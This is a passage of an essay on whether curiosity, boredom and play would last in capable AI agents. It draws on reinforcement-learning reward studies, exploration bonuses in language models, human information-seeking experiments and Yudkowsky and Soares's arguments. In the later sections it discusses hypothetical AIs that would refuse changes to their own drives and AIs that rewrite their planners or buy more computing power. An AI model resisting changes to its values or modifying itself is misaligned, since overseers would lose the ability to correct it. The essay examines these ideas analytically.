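A reward for novelty can produce more worms than a reward for worms. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that the extra reward makes up for something the agent cannot do. A bounded agent, one with limited knowledge, memory, time or computing power, may be unable to work out which actions lead to food. A reward for food then gives it little guidance until it happens to be close.

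To test this, they put the bird back in its corridors and let it see the worm, but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. From the worst starting position, it needed to look eight steps ahead to find a way to the worm. They searched for the best reward function at every planning depth from 0 to 9 and measured how well each agent did over 200,000 steps.

| Planning depth | Benefit of adding a reward for novelty |
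|---|---|
| 0 | None, because the bird does not plan and moves at random whatever its rewards |
| Between the extremes | Large, and in some cases worth at least two extra steps of planning |
| 8 or more | None, because the bird can always find its way to the worm |

Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), states outright the conjecture that no extra reward can help an unbounded agent. This follows almost directly from his definition of an unbounded agent as the best possible agent by the designer's own measure, which leaves nothing to improve. The experimental finding is more informative because it shows the benefit of extra reward disappearing at a particular and quite modest level of ability.

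Agents with other limits needed other rewards. One world had a dark room in the middle, with two squares that the agent could not tell apart. When rewarded only for food, the agent kept going in and out of the same side of the room, because its faulty model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side, and it ate 0.0138 worms per step. Sorg and colleagues then added a penalty for being where the model predicted badly, and a small reward for unfamiliar actions so that the agent would build a model. The agent took the longer route around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoided the room. Sorg likens this penalty to anxiety. The same reward function, unadjusted, also worked well in a world where a giant fan blew the agent off course.

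A short life also limits an agent. In another of Sorg's experiments, an agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each, or learn the harder task of carrying a worm to a pond to catch a fish, worth 1. An agent that lives for between 12,000 and 25,000 steps has time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it. The best reward function for such an agent made worms very attractive and fish very unpleasant, the reverse of their actual worth. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward function did the opposite, making fish attractive and worms unpleasant.

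These results support the prediction that a drive kept by selection because it helps a limited mind becomes less useful as the mind becomes less limited. In the version of the corridors with hidden worms, a bird with the novelty reward ate 0.0745 worms per step over the long run, while an agent that kept track of where the worm could not be ate 0.1153. That agent also checks one corridor after another, but it does so because it has worked out that a worm may be there, and it needs no reward for novelty. Reasoning of this kind might replace the drive in more capable agents. The agent behaves in the way that Soares attributed to curiosity but lacks the drive, which is roughly what he and Yudkowsky expect of a superintelligence.

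The prediction needs some qualification. In the planning experiment, the benefit was greatest at intermediate depths, so a drive might become more useful to a very limited agent as it improves, and less useful only later. Whether an agent is limited also depends on its world. Eight steps of planning are plenty on a grid of nine squares, but no real agent has enough computation to plan perfectly in a world as complicated as ours. And if the world keeps changing, exploration may always be worthwhile. The hidden worm kept moving, so the best reward for the bird encouraged it to explore for its whole life.

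A useless drive can persist, as the guppies' schooling did, but a strong taste for novelty would presumably send a perfect planner on detours that leave it with fewer worms. Selection would then act against the taste, as it did against an excessive dislike of thirst.

### A taste in place of knowledge

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels had reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Information, evolution and utility* (2006), they ask why people get utility from food and sex when only descendants count in evolution. Utility here means whatever an agent's choices maximise.

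In their model, an agent makes a single choice. It can accept an option, such as eating something, or reject it. It then either succeeds, for instance by surviving long enough to reproduce, or fails. The probability of success is p if it accepts and q if it rejects, so the fittest agent would accept exactly when p is greater than q. But the agent doesn't know these probabilities. It receives a noisy signal about each and has to use the same rule to turn both signals into estimates. Let δ stand for its estimate of p − q. Success gives it a utility of 1, and accepting gives it a further utility y whatever happens next. It therefore accepts when

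y + δ > 0.

If y is zero, the agent eats only because it believes eating will help it survive. If y is positive, it also eats because it likes eating.

The best value of y depends on what is true when the agent is undecided. Suppose y is zero and the agent's estimates give it no reason to prefer either choice. If eating really is no better or worse in such cases, on average, then adding a taste for food cannot improve its decisions. If eating is in fact better in those cases, a positive y would help. The ideal y makes the agent undecided exactly where the two choices are equally good:

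E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0.

One of the paper's examples shows how this works. The probability p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent knows it exactly. The probability q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is pure noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent takes both signals at face value. Without a taste for accepting, it is undecided when the signals are equal. In those cases p averages 1/2, so accepting is better by 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 on average. The best value of y, the taste for accepting, is 1/3. The agent is then undecided when its signal about p is 1/3 lower than its signal about q. In those cases p lies between 0 and 2/3 and averages 1/3, the same as q, so the taste makes up for the agent's tendency to overrate the alternative.

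Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution can adjust an agent's tastes much more easily than it can correct the agent's beliefs. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour whichever degree of liking works out best. Giving people inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take far more trial and error. People could not learn this for themselves either, because nobody has enough time to work out from experience which nutrients lead to healthy births.

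The strength of a taste therefore reflects how badly the agent misjudges an action, not how valuable the action is. An agent that likes sex and knows how to get it needs no separate taste for courtship, however important courtship may be. The model suggests that selection would add curiosity only where agents would otherwise underrate what they gain from finding things out.

Some errors are also harder to correct through experience than others. The economists imagine a swamp with poisonous snakes, where each crossing carries a one in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise harmless. They compare this with a poisonous mushroom that kills two in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the others very ill. Eating the mushroom is more dangerous than crossing the swamp, but survivors learn to avoid it. Someone who keeps crossing the swamp learns nothing until the fatal bite. Selection should therefore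 more strongly favor an inborn fear of snakes, one that persists even when someone says the swamp is safe. By the same logic, an inborn drive to explore would be most useful where agents that never explored would never find out what they had missed.

In most of their examples, better information about an option reduces the utility that selection attaches to it, in one case from 3/8 to 1/8. The exceptions include one where only the better-informed choice needs a corrective taste. In another example, the agent's information about accepting goes from useless to perfect, but the best utility falls only from at least 1 to 2/3, because its information about rejecting is still worthless. An agent that became very good at judging what curiosity would bring could still benefit from a liking for curiosity if it remained bad at judging the alternatives.

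### Where the two models agree

According to both models, a flawless agent would do best by wanting only success, and tastes for anything else help agents that make systematic mistakes. The agreement is not entirely independent, since Singh and colleagues quote the economists and Sorg names them as an influence. Samuelson and Swinkels prove a general result about a very simple agent that makes one decision and does not learn from it. The computer scientists show by trial and error that the same holds for agents that learn and plan over thousands of steps, though only in tiny worlds that the researchers mostly designed themselves. They also cover more kinds of limit, such as short lives and shallow planning, while the economists deal only with faulty beliefs.

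In both models, selection can change what agents want more easily than how they think. The economists assume that evolution cannot tailor an agent's beliefs to every situation. In the planning experiment, Sorg and his colleagues held the depth of planning fixed while they searched for the best reward. Such limits are reasonable to assume for kittens, but an AI system that could buy more computing power or rewrite its own planner might remove a limit instead of compensating for it. The case for useful drives would then depend on whether a drive used fewer resources than the extra planning it saved.

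Neither model includes rivals. The economists assume that an agent's success does not depend on how common other types of agent are, and every bird in the corridors lives alone. So we can learn from these models how selection can produce drives for things other than success, but much less about which of those drives would last when agents compete for the same resources.

### Curiosity bonuses and the noisy television

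Engineers were adding rewards for exploration long before anyone searched systematically for the best ones. In early versions, a program learns to predict what it will observe next and receives an intrinsic reward, separate from the task's reward, whenever its prediction is wrong. A wrong prediction may mean there is something to learn. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes a later version, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which predicts selected features of the scene. Another, called random network distillation, trains one network to match the outputs of a second network that never changes. The first network makes larger errors on unfamiliar inputs, so its error measures novelty.

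Rewarding a program for prediction error has a well-known flaw, the "noisy TV" problem. If the program comes across a television showing random static, it may go on watching indefinitely, because it can never predict the next picture, so the error and the reward stay high. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to reward learning progress, the rate at which the error falls. The program then gets no reward for watching static, which it never gets better at predicting, or for staying in a familiar room, where it has nothing left to learn.

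The remedy is hard to carry out because a program has to tell whether it is improving while its predictions are still poor. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still called the problem open. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested one approach on a 30-by-30 grid. Half of the squares each showed a fixed pattern of 200 pixels, and the other half showed new random pixels at every visit. Learning could not bring the average error on the random half below about 7.07. The program learned to estimate how much error to expect, and its reward took this estimate into account. After 35,000 steps, its average error on the learnable half fell to 1.86.

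The noisy television shows how a drive can stop being useful. A program that pursues surprise learns well in most places, until it meets surprises it can't learn from, such as television static. Engineers responded by narrowing the drive to surprises the program could learn from. This change seems harmless, since few people would miss an interest in static. But a program that seeks learning progress can still spend its time on facts that don't help with its task, and a designer who cared only about the task would want to remove its interest in those too.

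A common kind of bonus shrinks as the agent repeats an action in a given situation. Because this bonus depends on familiarity, it may fade while exploration is still useful or continue after exploration has stopped helping. Sorg's thesis includes a method that adjusts the reward function during the agent's life, in small steps, in whichever direction brings the designer more reward. Under such a method, a bonus for novelty should lose its weight once it no longer helps.

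### Exploration bonuses in language models

Large language models provide a more recent test. In a common form of training, a model answers problems, such as competition mathematics, and a program rewards the correct answers. Models trained this way often settle too early on a few methods and stop using others. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists more than a dozen earlier attempts to make them explore more, many of which add a bonus for uncertain, rare or unusual answers.

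Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with a bonus for answers that the model had assigned a low probability. They capped the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward so that it could never make a wrong answer worthwhile, and compared several ways of reducing it during training. Each score is the average percentage of correct answers over four sets of mathematics problems.

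| Treatment of the bonus | Average score |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 |
| Full strength throughout | 48.2 |
| Steady (linear) reduction | 48.7 |
| Reduction along a cosine curve | 49.7 |
| Full strength early, then abrupt removal | 50.6 |

A permanent bonus brought no overall gain. The best result came from exploring hard at first and then removing the bonus. This would make sense if exploration helps a learner that still has much to discover but hinders it later. The differences are small, though, and Dai and colleagues set the schedules in advance, so the bonus did not respond to the model's progress. In a separate experiment, they trained several estimators to predict the model's reward and gave a bonus where the estimators disagreed. This bonus shrank without a schedule because the estimators agreed more as training covered the same ground again. With 16 estimators, the average score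 rose from 46.5 to 48.6.

Novelty is also hard to measure in written answers. Dai and colleagues tried counting how often the model had given similar answers before, but their method put most answers into the same few groups. *Count Counts* (2025) estimates such counts with a small extra network, which worked better, and reports clear improvements on hard reasoning problems.

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) found that adding a novelty bonus directly to the reward made a model's answers more varied but lowered its scores on tests of general knowledge, outside the task it was trained on. The paper proposes using two models instead. An explorer trains with a strong novelty bonus, a filter removes its failed attempts, and a student learns from what remains, so the student gets the explorer's discoveries without ever receiving the bonus. If competing agents could divide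 the work like this, a population might need only a few explorers, and most of its members could do without a drive for novelty.

Other designers keep the bonus but restrict it. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), only correct answers can earn a reward for being unusual, however interesting the wrong ones are. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) has optional bonuses for variety and usefulness, each with a weight of just 0.1. These choices look a lot like trimming, because they reward novelty to the extent that it improves the results.

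Researchers often call these bonuses "curiosity", but *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* sets a stricter standard for the word. By that standard, a curious system has a model that predicts its environment and keeps updating it, receives a reward when the model improves, and chooses its actions to earn that reward. A bonus for improbable answers does not meet this standard, because it rewards the model for writing something unusual whether or not its predictions improve.

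Meeting the standard would not mean that a system feels curious. A reward term is a number that a program uses to adjust behaviour and is not evidence of a felt drive. In the step condition of the box experiment, the best reward for opening a box was −0.01, and the experiment does not settle whether to call that a small pleasure, a relief or neither. Language models add a further difficulty, because the bonus applies during training but not when people use the model. Training may leave the model with a habit of trying unusual approaches, but whether it pursues novelty for its own sake and whether it feels anything are separate questions.

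The same caution applies to drawing conclusions about animals from the box experiment. Singh and colleagues conclude that their framework explains why evolution would make play and exploration enjoyable, but it explains only why a reward signal would favour them. Showing that animals experience this signal as enjoyment requires evidence from animals. Even in humans, how much someone wants something can differ from how much they enjoy it. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, cite reports that people routinely overestimate how much satisfaction their choices will bring, and suggest that evolution may have separated wanting from enjoyment because this leads to better decisions. If so, selection could strengthen an agent's drive to explore without making exploration more enjoyable.

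## Curiosity and its replacement by calculation

Researchers can measure how much an animal wants to know something by how much it will give up for the answer. If the answer is useless, that amount shows how much the animal wants to know it apart from any use. Both people and monkeys will give something up for useless answers, sometimes a good deal.

### Paying for news that changes nothing

In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (2024), Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues had 565 people make repeated choices between two gambles. Each gamble would pay one of four amounts, and some came with a cue that revealed the amount straight away. Either way, people received their winnings as a lump sum after the experiment, and the researchers explained that the cue could not affect it. People chose the gamble with the cue 69% of the time. On average,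 they would give up 1 cent for the cue, which was 17% of the mean expected payout.

Four monkeys made similar choices for juice. They always found out how much was coming just before it arrived, so the cue only let them learn this sooner. One monkey would give up juice equal to 16% of the mean expected reward to get the cue.

Both species valued the cue more when the outcome was more uncertain. People would pay 1.06 cents when they could not predict the amount and 0.72 cents when they could. The researchers suggest that some people paid even when they could predict the amount because they wanted confirmation that the money was on its way. In two of the monkeys, they also recorded from the lateral habenula, a small and ancient part of the brain. Many neurons there responded to the combined value of the juice and information in an offer, so the monkeys' brains seem to value juice and useless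 information on a common scale. A weak electric current in the same place made the monkeys choose as though the offer had lost some of its value.

In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) instead required people to accept pain in exchange for information. Forty people watched coin flips. Before each flip they saw two possible prizes, but not which side of the coin would bring which. They could find out by accepting a burst of heat on the forearm, which the researchers had adjusted until each person rated it as low, moderate or high pain. The heat rated as high pain averaged 45.8°C. Anyone who refused waited just as long and still received the prize, but did not learn how big it was. People accepted even high pain in nearly half of the trials. They were more willing when the prizes were larger and when the two prizes differed more in size, although neither made the information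 any more useful.

*Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016) describes two earlier experiments in which people gave up less. Eighty people played a lottery with an even chance of winning 20 cents, and watched five cards turn over while they waited for the result. For a fee of up to 5 cents, taken from any winnings, the cards would show in advance whether they had won. People gave up 2.87% of the available winnings in one experiment and 2.75% in the other.

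These people's motives are less clear. For 37 of the 40 people in the first lottery experiment, the model that best explained their choices was one in which uncertainty is unpleasant for as long as it lasts. In the pain experiment, scores on a curiosity questionnaire did not predict who would buy information, but anxious people bought more of it when the pain was low. So some of what looks like curiosity may be a wish to end an uncomfortable wait. Hedonists would probably value that relief less than delight at an answer, since an agent that waited calmly would not need it.

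Outside the laboratory, early news about a reward is often useful. A monkey that learns which tree is in fruit can set off for it before its rivals do. The experimenters had to work to make their information useless, so a general appetite for such news may well be beneficial on average, and Bennett and colleagues suggest that it encourages useful exploration. The appetite persists when the benefit is gone, as one would expect of a drive that selection has not adapted to each case.

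### What information is worth

An agent without curiosity could decide what to find out by estimating the value of information, which is how much better it can expect to do by learning something before it acts:

VOI = Σ P(r) × max E[U(a) | r] − max E[U(a)]

- r is a possible result of a test, and P(r) is its probability.
- a is an action, and E[U(a)] is the payoff the agent expects from it now.
- E[U(a) | r] is the payoff the agent would expect from the action after seeing result r.
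- Each "max" picks the action with the highest expected payoff, and Σ adds up the possible results.

Suppose an agent needs energy and can drill at one of two sites. The safe site yields 5 units. The risky site has a 30% chance of yielding 12 units and otherwise yields nothing, so it yields 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 units on average. Without a test, the agent drills at the safe site and gets 5.

With a perfect test, the agent would go to the risky site 30% of the time and get 12 units, and go to the safe site the rest of the time and get 5. On average it would get 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 5 = 7.1 units. This is 7.1 − 5 = 2.1 units more than it would get by always choosing the safe site, so the agent should take the test if testing uses up fewer units than that.

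If the test gives the right answer only 80% of the time, it is worth less than half as much. It comes out positive 38% of the time. A positive result raises the chance of a rich site from 30% to about 63%, which makes the risky site worth about 7.6 units. After a negative result, the agent stays with the safe site. The agent's average rises to about 5.98 units, so the test is worth 0.98.

A test has value only to the extent that its result could change what the agent does. If the risky site could never yield more than 4 units, the test would be worth nothing, because the agent would drill at the safe site whatever it learned. By the same reasoning, the early news in all the experiments with gambles was worth nothing. Bennett and colleagues illustrate this instrumental view with a clairvoyant who charges $100 to predict whether share prices will rise. On that view, someone should pay only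 if they expect to make more than $100 from the prediction.

### Investigating without delight

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would most likely decide what to investigate by estimating the value of information, instead of relying on curiosity. They think people who expect AI to be curious overlook this possibility and imagine only a mind that delights in discovery and a mind that never looks into anything. If those were the only two possibilities, the second mind would have good reason to give itself a sense of delight.

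People often benefit from looking into things with no foreseeable benefit. Someone might dig up an odd patch of dirt just to see what is there and find buried treasure. The formula seems to give no help here, because the digger cannot list the possible results in advance or say what each would be worth.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people already have a sense of which oddities are worth investigating. A strange squawk from the bathroom makes them very curious and a discoloured patch of ground slightly curious, but nobody wakes up curious about why their hand is still attached to their wrist. Evolution produced this sense from many past cases in which investigating did or didn't prove useful. A mind without curiosity could study such cases directly and form a general idea of information that proves valuable for reasons nobody could foresee. It might then investigate every squawk, but dig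 up discoloured patches of ground only when digging took little effort.

Suppose 3 in every 1,000 odd patches hide something worth 500 units, and the rest hide nothing. An average patch is then worth 3 × 500 / 1,000 = 1.5 units. An agent that knows this should dig whenever digging uses less than 1.5 units, even if it has no particular reason to expect anything under that patch. To an observer, it would seem to be digging out of curiosity.

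Yudkowsky and Soares also expect calculation to direct attention better than curiosity does. Human curiosity developed long before science, and people often find a story about Thor throwing lightning bolts more interesting than the far more useful mathematics of lightning. A mind that estimated the value of information could redirect its attention as soon as a new field became useful, and would spend no time on useless puzzle games.

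They draw two conclusions, which need different support. The first is that a mind without curiosity would not adopt it. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. If someone pointed out how much it would enjoy being curious, it might agree, but it would decline because enjoyment would use resources that could go into cubes. They compare the offer to a drug that makes people feel delighted whenever they open a car door. Nobody needs the drug to go shopping, and it might lead people to keep opening and closing the door in the car park. This conclusion seems right, given that the AI already investigates whatever is worth investigating.

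The other conclusion is that an AI which began with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a calculation. The example of the titanium cubes counts against this. An AI that valued discovery for its own sake would foresee that its successor would make fewer useless discoveries, which would be a loss by its present standards. It would have the same reason to refuse the change as the maker of cubes has to refuse happiness. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, since they expect pressure towards efficiency on AIs that do not otherwise prefer to investigate in an emotional way, and they distinguish having a drive from endorsing it.

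Their prediction that calculation will replace curiosity therefore applies best to an agent that has an urge to investigate but doesn't value it, as someone might not value their urge to check their phone. An agent that loved finding things out would want to stay that way. Competition could still make such agents rare by favouring rivals that had never loved finding things out.

### Boredom and the cheesecake eater

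The same reasoning applies to boredom, which drives people to try new things. An agent faces the exploration–exploitation trade-off when it must choose between trying something new and repeating the best thing it has found. In the textbook version, it has a row of levers that give different rewards and too little time to pull them all. It does best to sample some, learn how much their rewards vary, and then keep pulling a good one until time runs out.

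Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and can only discover the best recipe by tasting. If it had a billion galaxies, it might use one of them and a million years to try every plausible kind, never the same one twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn the remaining galaxies into copies of the best cheesecake and eat those until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it would not care. Yudkowsky and Soares think the pattern would hold for any goal that an agent can only learn to satisfy by experiment, though they do not expect a real AI to want cheesecake.

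A simple calculation shows why exploration takes up a small part of a long life. Suppose an agent will eat N cheesecakes, and a new recipe is equally likely to have any quality between 0 and 1. Trying a new recipe usually means a worse meal today, but any improvement benefits every later meal. The agent does best to stop exploring when its favourite is within about 1/√N of perfect, which takes about √N attempts. It therefore tries around 10 recipes if it has 100 meals ahead, a tenth of its meals, and around 1,000 if it has a million ahead, a thousandth of its meals.

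Yudkowsky had made the case for boredom some years earlier, naming it with sympathy and consciousness as one of the three human qualities whose loss would most harm the future. He means a selective boredom. People don't need variety in their breathing and wouldn't benefit from getting bored with learning from evidence. Between these extremes, they want a steady supply of activities that teach them something new, and they want it for its own sake, even if the desire evolved because it made them explore. He imagines aliens without this desire who play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever made, over and over, and leave the search for a better game to machines that feel nothing.

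Some of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that people are like this, since many happily play the same racing game thousands of times. Others answered that such players notice new details or face new opponents, which seems true of some of them. But even if people get bored less easily than he supposes, the cheesecake eater is still far less prone to boredom than they are.

A critic on the same forum raised a more serious objection, calling boredom a universal instrumental value. Boredom mainly makes people avoid going over the same ground, and any efficient search of a large, mostly unexplored space does the same. The optimiser in Yudkowsky's example stops exploring only because it has exhausted the possibilities. On this view, an efficient civilisation with plenty left to discover would keep behaving as though it were easily bored.

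Work on human boredom gives the critic some support. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021) propose that boredom signals the value of exploring the outside world, and mental fatigue the value of pausing to think. In their model, a task gives an agent less information as it becomes familiar, while other options become more informative by comparison, so the agent moves back and forth between tasks. They cite a standard formula that gives each option a bonus of √(2 ln n / nᵢ), where n is the total number of choices so far and nᵢ is the number of times the agent has chosen that option. For an option tried 10 times, the bonus is 0.96 after 100 choices, 1.36 after 10,000 and 1.66 after a million. An agent that uses this formula always returns to a neglected option eventually, but more and more rarely.

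Changing conditions also favour continued exploration. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues point out in *Merits of Curiosity* that an agent that explores everywhere once and then settles in one region will miss whatever appears elsewhere later. The cheesecake eater can stop exploring because the best recipe stays the best, but stopping altogether would be risky in a world where rivals keep inventing things.

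The critic is therefore probably right about the behaviour, at least while there are useful things left to find. But a program can skip places it has already searched without finding repetition unpleasant, so the argument gives little reason to expect boredom to survive as a feeling or as a desire for novelty. The variety would also be narrow, since an agent that wants cheesecake would try new cheesecakes and technology that might improve them, but would have no reason to take up the violin. Whether a search space is exhausted also depends on what the searcher wants. An agent that wants energy could run out of mathematics worth doing, even if mathematics may be endless for someone who wants to understand it.

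### Learning what is worth finding out

The agent that dug up odd patches of dirt knew that 3 in 1,000 of them hid something valuable. It would have struggled to learn this from experience, because after digging up 100 patches it would have a 74% chance of having found nothing, and if it trusted that record it would stop. An agent that kept digging out of curiosity would eventually learn that digging was worthwhile. This supports the commenter who asked how a mind becomes capable of planning its investigations, and fits the finding that rewards for novelty help agents that cannot plan far ahead.

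But an AI might not have to rely on its own experience. A commenter under *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* lists several conditions that make curiosity worth having. The environment must contain surprises, but not so many that the agent can learn nothing. The agent must be able to remember and use what it learns, and must live long enough to benefit. The commenter adds that plants are never curious and the young are more curious than the old.

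AI agents that share their experience can avoid some of these conditions. They can learn from the enormous record humans have left, including videos of people attempting idiotic stunts, so curious humans may have already done much of the exploring for them. They can also explore as a population. The commenter describes a method in which each agent commits completely to one theory of how the world works and acts on it until it succeeds or fails, and the whole population learns from the result. Together the agents would explore very efficiently, although each would be more like a fanatic and none would be curious.

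One participant in a forum discussion thinks that a curiosity drive is probably essential early in an AI's training, but that developers could plausibly switch it off once the AI understood why exploring is useful. The chess program AlphaZero, for example, learned when to protect its queen without any built-in attachment to the piece. Developers might also want to switch curiosity off, because an AI that is supposed to rescue someone from a burning house should not be torn between helping and observing how people behave when they are on fire.

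So a growing mind has good reason to be curious, because it needs to learn, but much less reason to stay curious afterwards. Its curiosity would be more likely to last if it came to value discovery before it could edit itself. On Yudkowsky's account of godshatter, something similar happened to humans, who enjoyed finding things out long before they learned to plan.

### The price of estimating

The calculation in the drilling example was simple because the agent had two sites, one test and known probabilities. A real agent would have to consider what each discovery might lead it to do next, what it might learn from that, and so on. Agrawal and colleagues note that exact calculation is usually intractable outside special cases. Researchers rely on approximations such as the formula with n and nᵢ, which requires only counting.

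This weakens the contrast between curiosity and calculation. In Agrawal and colleagues' general scheme, an agent adds the value of information to the ordinary value of each action and picks the action with the highest total. The bird in the corridors did the same with its reward for novelty. Like that reward, a counting formula does not depend on whether an option could lead to anything useful. An agent with limited computing power might therefore replace its curiosity with a rule that still led it to investigate many useless things.

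The experiments with gambles could distinguish a drive from a calculation, much as the empty energy store distinguished the stayer from the quitter. An agent that only calculates would stop paying once it learned the information was useless, but people kept paying.

Simple drives can also perform very well. Gruaz and colleagues simulated agents that explored many artificial environments in pursuit of six intrinsic rewards, including novelty, surprise and information gain, which measures how much an observation changes the agent's model of the world. They scored each agent on how many places it discovered, how accurate its model became and how evenly it kept visiting all the places. The best single reward depended on the environment and the score. But agents that sought a combination of novelty and information gain came close to the best performance on all three scores in every type of environment,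 and they also did very well at collecting external rewards. In environments like these, a calculation that required much more computation would improve little on these two simple drives.

These were small simulated worlds, while Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of a superintelligence, which could make much finer estimates with little effort. As with the 100 puzzles, an agent has reason to allow useless inquiry only while checking for usefulness takes more effort than it saves, and even then the agent doesn't need to delight in the inquiry.

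### What language models do with free time

Researchers can observe what a language model does when nobody gives it a task. For *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 texts from 16 open models. They started each text with a few words that suggested no topic, such as "Actually," or with punctuation alone, and left out the formatting that normally marks a conversation. The output differed by model family. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. Meta's Llama models wrote most often about literature, at 9.1%. DeepSeek's models wrote about religion more than the others did, and Alibaba's Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

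Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen's exam questions reflect its training data, and they think the same may be true of the programming and mathematics that all four families produced. In addition, 10.3% of Qwen's texts and 1.9% of DeepSeek's got stuck repeating a phrase. Once the repetition began, it almost always continued until the text reached its maximum length, uninterrupted by anything resembling boredom. But the texts show what a model is likely to write, which may differ from what it would choose to do.

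In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring choice by offering 20 models pairs of tasks and making them carry out the ones they picked. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, which was either tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, or creative, such as writing crossword clues. When tedious and creative tasks had the same output lengths, models chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. The difference was larger in more capable models.

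The researchers also told the models that they had free time and could write whatever they liked. Another model classed 336 of the 400 essays as contemplative, and the most common themes were memory and attention. Wang and colleagues then wrote questions that would call for this kind of writing and compared them with real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the contemplative questions to every type of real question. The models differed more when they also had a web browser and could run programs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures and simulations, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

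Reading about astronomy for no assigned reason looks a lot like curiosity, but small changes in the setting can matter. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), agents built on Claude Opus turned to philosophy in all three of their runs, whereas agents built on GPT-5 and o3 started projects in all six of theirs. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) points out that even an agent designed to choose its own goals does so within limits set by its design and its prompt. A model told that it has free time may also write what someone with free time might write.

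Anthropic also reports on its models' task preferences in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos cover just five features of tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. A preference for difficult tasks might be related to curiosity, but none of the five features measures curiosity directly.

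Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they found do not come from the models' training objectives. For instance, developers reward models for doing tedious work, yet the models avoid it. This argument is reasonable for the later stages of training, when developers turn a model into an assistant, but much weaker for the earlier stage, when the model learns to predict human writing. People constantly complain about tedious work, and those who can write about anything often become contemplative. The preference for contemplative questions is also partly expected because the researchers built the questions from texts that the models already tended to produce.

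A comparison with models that had completed only the first stage would help separate these causes, but Wang and colleagues had no access to such models. For now, imitation could explain most of what these studies found. That would not make the preferences unreal, since a child can pick up a love of astronomy from a parent and still love it. A better test of curiosity would copy the experiments with gambles and check whether a model gives up something it otherwise prefers in return for an answer it can't use.

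### Mathematics without the mathematicians

Mathematicians are already dealing with a version of this problem. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours. Three days later, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding and insight.

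The medallists explain that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new understanding, because nobody could do it without a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed the idea, simplified it and connected it to what they already knew, until a student could learn it from a textbook. An AI company that treats problems as a benchmark can stop at the solution. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers faster and faster could "destroy fertile ground", and that ideas from AI will never become fully alive unless mathematicians are willing to develop them.

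The results that made human curiosity about mathematics useful to everyone else can therefore now come without it. The medallists still want to understand fluids, and OpenAI's announcement did not weaken that desire, but fewer people may need them to satisfy it. Nothing in the declaration addresses whether the agents that did the work understood anything or cared about the answer, and its argument would apply either way.

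Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed many times. Mathematicians moved from geometric construction to symbols and then to computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks it may take a community of mathematicians to interpret what AI produces, and he doesn't think this is necessarily a defect.

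His history shows that understanding can survive large changes in method. It gives less reason to expect that a village will form, because interpreting a proof takes people years and the company that announced the result may have no use for the interpretation. In the past, anyone who wanted new theorems had to support people who wanted to understand them.

The medallists give two kinds of reason for caring about understanding. The first is practical: modern science and technology depend on mathematical tools, and new tools have come from understanding. If that were the only reason, their complaint would lose its force once AI could produce the tools without human understanding. But they also describe mathematics as a way to comprehend shapes, numbers and nature, and worry that people will lose sight of what the work was for. This second part of the complaint holds only if understanding is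 worth having for its own sake, so more or better theorems would not answer it.

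## Play when skills can be copied

Play may be the only way a young animal can learn certain skills, but a machine can copy skills from another machine. If play is for practice, competing AI agents would have little reason to play.

### Play and games

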